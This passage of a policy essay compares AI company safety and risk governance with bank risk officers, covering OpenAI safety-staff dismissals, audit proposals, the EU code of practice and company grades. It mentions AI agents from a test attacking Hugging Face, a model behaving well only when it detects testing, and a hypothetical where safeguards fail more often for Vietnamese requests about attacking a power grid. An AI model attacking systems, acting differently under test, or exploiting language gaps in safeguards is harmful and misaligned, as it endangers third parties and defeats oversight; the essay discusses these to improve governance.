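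Two statements from OpenAI are reasons not to take the comparison too far. The company said its safety practices were still rigorous and that descriptions of reduced testing weren't "very fair". It also said Candela had been closely involved in preparing the new framework, so OpenAI didn't wait for him to leave before weakening it.

By August 2026 a later head of Preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, no longer led the team either. At least three people had therefore left the post in just over two years, whereas HBOS had three group risk directors in about four years. Even if they all left by choice, each successor had to find out what the last one had promised. A former employee told Obsolete that even current staff couldn't easily find this out, because details of safety procedures were "very siloed".

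### A contested dismissal in February 2026

In early 2026 OpenAI also disbanded its mission alignment team, which had taken over some of Brundage's projects. The team's job was to promote the company's stated mission of making sure AGI benefits everyone. OpenAI moved its seven members to other teams and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. As with Mądry, the new title sounds at least as senior as the old one, but a futurist has no obvious say in the company's current decisions.

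That February the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive who opposed its plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. According to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, the company said it dismissed her for sexually discriminating against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false".

Her case resembles Paul Moore's at HBOS, because both companies said the person lost their job over how they treated colleagues. The timing of a dismissal is weak evidence of the real reason for it when the person's job is to object. A safety executive who opposes one plan a month will have opposed something in the month before she loses her job, whatever the reason. Someone can also be right about a product and have treated a colleague badly.

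### The October 2026 dismissals

The best-documented dispute began with the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. OpenAI let both METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, examine internal records. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was METR's technical contact, and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation.

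On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired both men and Jasmine Wang, who helped lead its work on safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough). The Journal's sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). OpenAI said only that its investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*).

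The safety team members OpenAI fired say it gave each of them a different reason. Korbak says that the head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard then took his badge and walked him out. He says OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as writing, "Talking to METR was my job."

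Balesni says OpenAI told him that he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked company secrets. He denies ever sharing any. He had been working with other AI companies on commitments to keep their models monitorable, meaning that people can follow what a model is doing by reading its written reasoning. Korbak and colleagues wrote in their open letter that board members and senior executives knew about this work, and that Balesni removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

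Wang's case concerned an executive's email. She says she had access to the inbox for recruiting, asked IT to remove her access when she no longer needed it, and was still waiting when she accidentally clicked on a sensitive message. She says she told the executive within minutes.

On 8 October, the three published their letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. They denied being the source of a September news article about OpenAI's Astra model, which had raised concerns that the company was making its models harder to monitor. They said the article had damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They had also heard a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which they said nobody at OpenAI had raised with them.

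OpenAI replied the next day that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told NPR that all three had violated policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It also shared a memo, sent to staff before the letter appeared, in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." METR declined to comment on the firings.

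### Misconduct, pretext or an unclear rule?

OpenAI may be right. A company whose models could help people break into computer networks has to protect its secrets, and it must be able to dismiss anyone who leaks them, even a well-meaning safety researcher. OpenAI may also have evidence it can't publish without exposing the same secrets or inviting a lawsuit.

Balesni calls the firings "pretextual" and thinks OpenAI punished the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Wang had been inconvenient for OpenAI because she coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up, and 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition calling for it, according to the letter. But it seems unlikely that OpenAI fired her to stop the movement she helped start, since hundreds of others had signed the petition and kept their jobs.

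A third possibility is that the two sides honestly disagreed about the rules. The three wrote that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that "internal policies were being developed in real time". Korbak could have believed he was following the rules while his managers believed he was breaking them. This wouldn't explain Wang's dismissal, though, which had nothing to do with METR.

Staff at a large bank are in a clearer position when they talk to its supervisor than OpenAI's staff were with METR, because the supervisor has legal powers to examine the bank. METR had only the access that OpenAI chose to give it, so OpenAI also decided how much its own staff could tell METR.

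The dismissals could discourage other staff even if all three people deserved them. Suppose a researcher who stayed at OpenAI notices that a log is missing from the files METR has received. In September she might have messaged METR the same afternoon. Now she doesn't know which of Korbak's messages led to his dismissal, so she asks a lawyer first and waits four days for an answer. If METR's investigation is short, it may be over by then.

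OpenAI could reduce this harm, without discussing anyone's conduct, by telling staff exactly what they may share with an evaluator and who can approve exceptions. The three asked for such rules in their letter. In a memo, the research leader "strongly" agreed with their recommendations.

### Questions from Congress

The dispute then reached Congress. Twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked Altman on 29 October to promise not to fire people who share safety information, according to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026). They also asked what the three had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns or talking to safety groups. They requested answers by 13 November.

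By then, reports had emerged that during its investigation OpenAI had checked the three researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research.

This makes the case harder to judge, because neither OpenAI nor the researchers can use the missing messages to support their account. Many people use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy, so using them doesn't show that anyone shared a secret. But a company could reasonably object to staff discussing a sensitive investigation in messages that nobody can check afterwards.

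The members of Congress also pointed out that, months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees had warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Citing the New York Times, the members wrote that executives had replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. OpenAI's August reply to an earlier letter from Casar did not mention this warning.

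This case is the closest of the AI cases to the warnings at the banks. In one way it is stronger than Moore's case, because his warning did not concern the loans that destroyed HBOS. The two employees warned about monitoring in tests, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face came out of a test. Their warning may still look better in hindsight than it was, as warnings at banks can.

On the day of the members' letter, OpenAI said it had replayed the incident with its new monitors, which flagged the attack more than 30 hours in advance. This supports the two employees, because it suggests better monitoring could have given the company time to intervene. However, it is easier to build a monitor that catches an attack you already know about. Improving safeguards after an incident is also trial and error, which works only if the company can recover from each error.

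Another safety lead at OpenAI, David Robinson, resigned around this time. He told NPR's Scott Simon that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 10 October). Robinson chose to leave, so unlike Korbak, Wang and Balesni, he wasn't answering an accusation of misconduct. But outsiders can't easily verify that a company's culture is broken. The reply to the two employees about monitoring is more specific evidence of a broken culture, if the account of it is accurate.

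### Departures and disagreement at Anthropic

Safety staff have left other companies too. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four senior people who left OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI that week, for varying reasons. Sharma's letter is better evidence that he resigned over the state of the world than that he resigned over how Anthropic treated its staff.

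Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic in September attracted far more attention, had worked on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). He was not on the safety staff, so although he could criticise the company's direction, it was not his job to check it.

Evan Hubinger, who publicly agreed with Coxon, did have a safety job. Within days Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slowing down too. He said that an extra year or two before models become critically capable could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong" if companies used the time to make models safer, according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). In November he paused the general release of new advanced models.

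This is the opposite of what happened at the banks, where executives pushed ahead while their risk officers objected. It isn't clear that Hubinger changed Amodei's mind, because Amodei had been worried about these risks for years.

Journalists watch OpenAI closely, and its former employees are unusually willing to talk, so its prominence in this history doesn't show that it treats safety staff worse than its competitors do. A company such as Google DeepMind or Meta could have had similar disputes that ended in a quiet transfer.

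### When OpenAI accepted the advice

Safety staff have won some arguments at OpenAI as well. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign helped change its exit agreements. By late October 2026, according to the members of Congress, OpenAI had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, a much bigger concession than most bank risk officers ever won. The Hugging Face attack probably did more to cause the pause than any employee's argument.

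The dismissed researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their case as an excuse to stop working with METR or to limit its access. OpenAI kept working with METR and included it in the November pilot of embedded assessments, but the fear about access may have come true, given how narrow that access looked.

So OpenAI followed at least part of the researchers' advice after firing them. HBOS similarly raised the rank of its risk function but removed Moore. A company can sincerely accept a safety employee's recommendations and still have fired her unfairly. It can also adopt them in name and then, as HBOS did, appoint people who won't use the new powers.

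### Where the likeness to banks fails

The October case shows only the last step of the bank sequence. Washington Mutual kept Ronald Cathcart out of meetings about its crisis, whereas OpenAI had Korbak and Balesni working on its most sensitive investigation until shortly before it fired them. Mądry was reassigned and replaced but stayed at the company. Like Moore, the safety executive dismissed in February had raised an objection before losing her job. There are no reports of an attempt to move her to another role first.

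Most of these people weren't risk officers either. Leike ran a research programme, Brundage gave advice and Wang managed a safety project, and none of them had the formal power to approve or block a release. When a bank removes its CRO, its supervisor can ask who now signs off on the largest loans. An AI company that loses a safety researcher may lose knowledge and an internal critic without having a vacancy it must fill.

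Safety researchers can also find another job more easily than a bank's risk officer who has fallen out with her chief executive. Leike went to a direct competitor, as did John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who worked on alignment. Safety researchers therefore have less to lose if they resign or are dismissed, so AI companies would probably see more departures than banks even if both treated their staff equally well.

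The biggest difference is in the evidence available. The FCA and PRA had HBOS's internal papers when they published their account, 11 years after Moore lost his job, and Congress obtained David Andrukonis's email to the head of Freddie Mac. Those inquiries happened because the companies had failed. No public inquiry has obtained OpenAI's records of the October dismissals. Individual members of Congress can ask for the records but can't force the company to hand them over.

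The AI cases also became public for a different reason, mostly that the researchers were willing to post their side online. The record would miss safety employees who signed confidentiality agreements or who wanted to keep working quietly in the field.

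## Which safeguards would make an AI company's risk function credible?

Outsiders can rarely see an AI company's internal records, so its risk function is credible only if people who don't trust the company's executives still have good reason to believe the risk function's findings.

### Starting with internal audit

Schuett wants AI companies to appoint internal auditors, who could check for several problems in how a company evaluates its models. The company may never test for a particular dangerous ability, or its laboratory tests may be a poor guide to how the model behaves in use. Staff who are keen to release a model may play down a worrying result without realising it. A model might also behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested.

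An auditor could review the tests without repeating them. She could ask how the company chose them, sit in on the meetings where staff interpret the results, and compare the safety policy with what people did. If the policy commits the company to pausing when its safeguards are inadequate, everyone who would suffer from a pause has a reason to find the safeguards adequate that the auditor doesn't share. She could also hear concerns from employees who don't trust their managers, without any secrets leaving the company.

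Schuett's example of a badly informed board is OpenAI's board in November 2023. Its members reportedly felt that Sam Altman had withheld information from them before they fired him. Schuett admits that nobody can tell whether an auditor would have changed anything.

Schuett also warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are formally independent. Suppose the head of audit wants to review how the company tests for hacking skills. The head of research agrees at once, but asks her to wait until after the next release because the only two people who can explain the tests are busy. Three releases later, she still hasn't started, though nobody has refused her request. Schuett's remedy is to use outsiders too, such as external auditors and independent testers. The head of audit could also report every postponement to the board, which would at least make the pattern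 visible.

### Who the auditors are and what they can see

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes different versions of such a function. In all of them, it reports to the board, which approves the audit plan. The company has to decide whom to hire, what to show them and how often to audit.

In-house auditors know the company and can work within its security systems, but outsiders may doubt their independence. If the auditors come from the company's safety teams, they may also end up checking controls they designed. An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner, but it may want to sell the company other services, and the company has to share sensitive information with it. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists for particular jobs. A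 company can start auditing before it has a full in-house team. The British bank Monzo began with a fully outsourced audit function and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

The choice of what to show auditors affects independence. Organisation charts, board minutes and written procedures show how the company intends to control a risk. To find out whether the controls work, auditors need interviews, incident records, system logs and test results. The credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and written policies in 2017, but hackers broke in through known software flaws that it had failed to fix.

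Companies reasonably worry about leaks, especially of model weights, the files that someone would need to copy a model. But they can limit what auditors see and for how long. OpenAI, for example, let the evaluator Apollo Research read the private reasoning of two models for a limited time and at a limited rate. Gomez and colleagues argue that if a company refuses access altogether, its auditors should give only "limited assurance" and explain why. This professional rule would be very useful at an AI company, because the refusal would then appear in a report that the board has to read.

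Schuett found few candidates who knew both AI and auditing, and suggests training auditors in AI and AI governance experts in auditing. The shortage is worst for audits of the models. Security audits can borrow from established computer auditing, and audits of how the company makes decisions need little technical knowledge. An ordinary bank auditor could find out who approved a release, what they had read and whether an objection reached the directors. Those are also the most important facts about a risk function's independence, so the shortage of experts is a poor reason to delay auditing the company's decisions.

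Audits are also slow relative to model releases. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a yearly audit's findings could be three models out of date before the next audit. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, around half the gap between releases, so auditors can't approve each model without greatly slowing the company. Instead, they can check the release process once or twice a year and leave individual models to the risk function.

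### The EU's code of practice

Schuett doubts that companies will do enough of this voluntarily. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the closest thing AI companies have to bank rules. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. The code, which independent experts drafted, describes one way to comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part.

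A company satisfies the code's provision on responsibilities if:

- a board committee or other independent body oversees risk management
- the executives who run research and products are responsible for managing the risks they create
- at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors this work, and has no responsibility for research or products
- someone such as a head of internal audit tells the board whether the whole arrangement is adequate

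This is the banks' three lines model with a board committee on top, and the third item is a ban on dual-hatting. Jared Kaplan probably couldn't be the monitoring executive while he is Anthropic's chief science officer, and Mia Glaese probably couldn't either while she is responsible for both research and safety at OpenAI. But either company could appoint somebody else and let the same people keep making the important decisions, because the code doesn't give the monitoring executive the power to stop a release.

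The code also requires boards to check whether these people have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Bank rules don't mention computing power, but an AI risk function can't test much without it. OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly never got the share of computing power it had been promised.

The code's provisions on incentives are much weaker. Companies have to promote a "healthy risk culture", and the suggested signs of one include incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, staff saying in anonymous surveys that they feel comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against anyone who informs the authorities. The code has no equivalent of the banks' rules on deferring bonuses or on who sets a risk officer's pay, so a company could follow it and still pay its risk executive almost entirely in stock options.

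Independent outside evaluators must normally test a new model too. A company can skip this if the model is no riskier than one already judged safe, or if the company searched early and found nobody qualified. By the time the model goes on sale, the company usually has to send the EU's AI Office a report explaining how it decided to proceed and whether the evaluators' findings affected the decision. The company may redact only what national security law requires.

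### Can the EU enforce it?

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission describes the code as voluntary, and companies may show that they comply with the Act in other ways. The Act itself is binding. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

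A company doesn't break the law just by having no head of audit. The AI Office would have to show that the company's risk management falls short of the Act as a whole. It could fairly easily establish that the executive in charge of monitoring also runs research, but proving that a company has an unhealthy culture would be much harder.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese news article, that the Office also has a confidential channel for whistleblowers. But Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that its model evaluation unit had only 36 staff just before the new powers began. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had asked for 100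 in the Commission's AI safety unit. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post, according to 高.

### How the companies rate

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts read evidence gathered up to 3 June and gave nine companies letter grades in six areas. The index averages their grades, though not every expert graded every area.

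It has no separate grade for risk officers or audit. Both fall under "risk governance", one of four topics within the grade for safety frameworks, and each expert decided how much weight to give that topic.

| Company | Who checks risk | Audit in its published framework | Safety frameworks grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer | Outside check of procedures about once a year | B- |
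| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group, which executives can overrule | Outside audits of security controls | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | No dedicated risk executive | None described | C |
| Meta | Director of Alignment and Risk, supervised by the Chief AI Officer | None described | C- |
| xAI | No central body, only "risk owners" | None described | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | No published framework | No published framework | D- |
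| Z.ai | No published framework | No published framework | D- |
| DeepSeek | No published framework | No published framework | F |
| Mistral | No published framework | No published framework | F |

None of these frameworks describes the kind of internal audit function that Schuett proposed. Google and Meta are large listed companies that probably have internal auditors for their finances, but their AI frameworks give those auditors no role. The experts also criticised OpenAI for letting executives overrule its advisory group, and DeepMind for leaving it unclear who could stop a release.

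The grades depend mostly on what companies publish, so a company with a well-written policy and a captured risk function could get a B, while one with good arrangements it hasn't published could fail. The index's entry on Anthropic's officer describes the post as "the dedicated executive risk role" without mentioning that its holder is also the chief science officer. The evidence also predates OpenAI's July reorganisation.

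### Outside reviewers and evaluators on the premises

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. It also promised the trust regular briefings. The power to approve reviewers addresses a weakness seen at HBOS, which asked its own auditor to investigate Paul Moore's complaints. A body like the trust could have rejected that choice.

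But Anthropic still proposes the reviewers, and they only advise. They say whether the analysis is rigorous, where they disagree with it, and whether the company was right to remove information from the published version. According to the Future of Life Institute, a review is compulsory only if the report covers a model above Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and leaves out important information. Otherwise somebody has to ask for one. If the reviewers conclude that a model is too dangerous, the trust can't normally block the model and has to rely on the directors it elected.

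OpenAI is piloting embedded assessments, in which four outside organisations work on its premises. These assessors should notice problems earlier than a reviewer who reads a finished report, though only in what OpenAI lets them see. Like embedded risk officers at banks, they would also need to rotate.

Bank supervisors have long placed their own examiners inside the largest banks, and a bank can't remove them after an unwelcome finding. OpenAI's assessors would have similar protection if their contracts ran for several years, let them publish their conclusions and could be ended early only with the board's approval.

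### Matching safeguards to the routes to capture

The table below combines these proposals with the lessons from banks. No company has all the safeguards, and executives could get around each one.

| Route to capture | Safeguard | Outside sign that it works | Way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and equity | The board sets risk staff's pay, and they must sell most of their shares | The company publishes the policy and the risk head's shareholding | An executive hints at a large share grant in a later job |
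| Reporting line | The risk head reports to the chief executive and a board committee, and meets the committee alone every quarter | The company publishes how often they met alone | The chief executive asks to "agree the numbers" first |
| Second roles | The risk head has no part in research or products | The company lists all the risk head's duties | A research executive keeps the real decision |
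| Closeness to developers | Someone outside the development team approves exceptions and changes to tests | Outside reviewers see the original test as well as the final one | Developers choose an easy test at the start |
| Career prospects | The head of audit is permanent, and risk staff can't join a team soon after reviewing its work | The company publishes how many staff move between risk and research | An executive promises a job after the waiting period |
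| Removal | The board approves it, and the company tells a regulator about resignations too | The regulator interviews everyone who leaves the post | The company pays the risk head to leave and say little |
| Lack of information or resources | Test results reach the risk head and outside evaluators at the same time, and the board approves the budget | Evaluators publish what they asked for and didn't get | Staff discuss awkward results without writing them down |

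Most of these evasions leave a trace that a determined outsider could find, such as a share grant or a resignation. Tests that are too easy and unrecorded conversations are the hardest to detect, and a company depends on employees who are willing to speak up about them.

### One dispute at two companies

Two hypothetical companies, A and B, each plan to release a model on 1 September. Both have a rule that the model's safeguards may fail in no more than 1% of attempts to get help attacking a power grid. On 10 August a tester finishes 1,000 attempts. The safeguards failed in three of the 900 English attempts and six of the 100 Vietnamese attempts. The overall failure rate is 0.9%, which passes, but the rate in Vietnamese is 6%. An attacker can choose which language to use, so the Vietnamese rate matters more. Fixing the problem will take five weeks.

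Company A has none of the safeguards in the table. The tester reports the finding to the head of safety, whose boss is the head of research. The head of research correctly points out that the rule doesn't set a separate limit for each language. The head of safety, who owns $10 million in shares, finds this argument a little convenient but can't refute it. The board receives a summary that gives the failure rate as 0.9%. An outside evaluator had two days with the model and tested it only in English. The company releases the model on schedule. Everyone has followed the rule, so investigators would find no violation even if somebody later used the model to attack a power grid.

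At Company B, the same result reaches the head of risk and an embedded evaluator on the day the tester finishes. The head of research makes the same argument, but the head of risk interprets the rules, and she decides that the limit applies to each language. The head of research appeals to the board's risk committee. The company can't release the model until the committee decides, so he has no reason to stall.

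The committee meets on 14 August. The evaluator has run another 200 attempts in Vietnamese, and the safeguards failed in 11 of them. He also mentions that nobody has tried any other language. The directors order the fix and ask for tests in 20 more languages while the engineers work on it. The model is ready on 18 September, 17 days late.

The directors might have decided to release the model on time, perhaps because a rival's model already gave the same help. The head of risk would then have lost the argument without being captured, and the company would have had to explain the decision in its report to the AI Office.

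Company B was also lucky in its tester. If she had tested the model only in English, both companies would have released it on 1 September, and Company B's safeguards would have made no difference. Its internal auditors might have noticed the gap later, when they reviewed how the company chooses its tests.

### Delay, secrecy and evaluators' independence

A seventeen-day delay can hurt a company if a competitor releases its model in the meantime. Schuett accepts that audit would slow companies down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would probably have found flaws that would have added weeks or months. He replies that rushing can hurt companies too, citing the $100 billion in market value that Alphabet lost after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The comparison is weak because an embarrassing demonstration is very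 different from a dangerous model, and share prices often recover. A better reply is that much of the delay comes from finding problems late. If Company B had tested in Vietnamese in July, it could have released the model on time.

Every additional person who sees a company's secrets can leak them, which is a good reason to have evaluators work on the company's own computers and to restrict what they can copy. The risk of leaks does little to justify keeping test results from evaluators, since results are far less useful to a thief than model weights.

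The evaluators' independence is a more serious difficulty. The index's experts noted that developers, including OpenAI and DeepMind, offer to pay their outside testers, and that other companies disclose little about whether their testers can publish freely. If one AI company provided $1 million of an evaluator's $4 million annual budget, a harsh report could cost the evaluator a quarter of its income. The code defines an independent evaluator as one with no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company, but it doesn't specify how large a fee creates dependence.

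Companies could pay into a common fund that chooses the evaluators, so that no company could punish a critical evaluator by refusing to pay it. American national banks fund their supervisor, the OCC, in roughly this way, through compulsory fees.

A fund wouldn't stop evaluators from depending on the company for access, so even one that takes no money has to worry about being invited back. The code partly addresses this by requiring that evaluators get adequate access and enough time, typically at least 20 business days, and that the company tell the AI Office what it gave them. The company can also have the evaluators tell the AI Office directly, which would be better because they know what they asked for and didn't get.

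### What could replace the supervisor?

Most of the banks' protections depend on a supervisor that can demand documents, hear why a risk officer left and punish the bank. The AI Office can demand documents from companies that sell advanced models in the EU and can punish them, but the code doesn't require a company to tell the office when its head of risk leaves.

According to the index, an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. This would provide an outside check that most AI companies now lack. But the company picks and pays the auditor, who checks only whether it complied with the law, not whether a release was wise. The auditor also can't order the company to change anything.

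Anthropic's trust could do another part of the supervisor's job. The trustees already approve outside reviewers. The policy could also require their consent before the company removes its Responsible Scaling Officer, and let them interview the officer in private. This would cost almost nothing. However, the trust gets its powers from the company's own documents, has no inspectors, and can't impose fines.

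Even a supervisor with broad legal powers may act too late, as Silicon Valley Bank's did. The AI Office has fewer people and less experience, and it oversees companies whose products change every few months. As a small first step, it could use its information-request power to ask each company who has left its top risk post in the past two years, and then speak to those people itself. This would probably need no new law.
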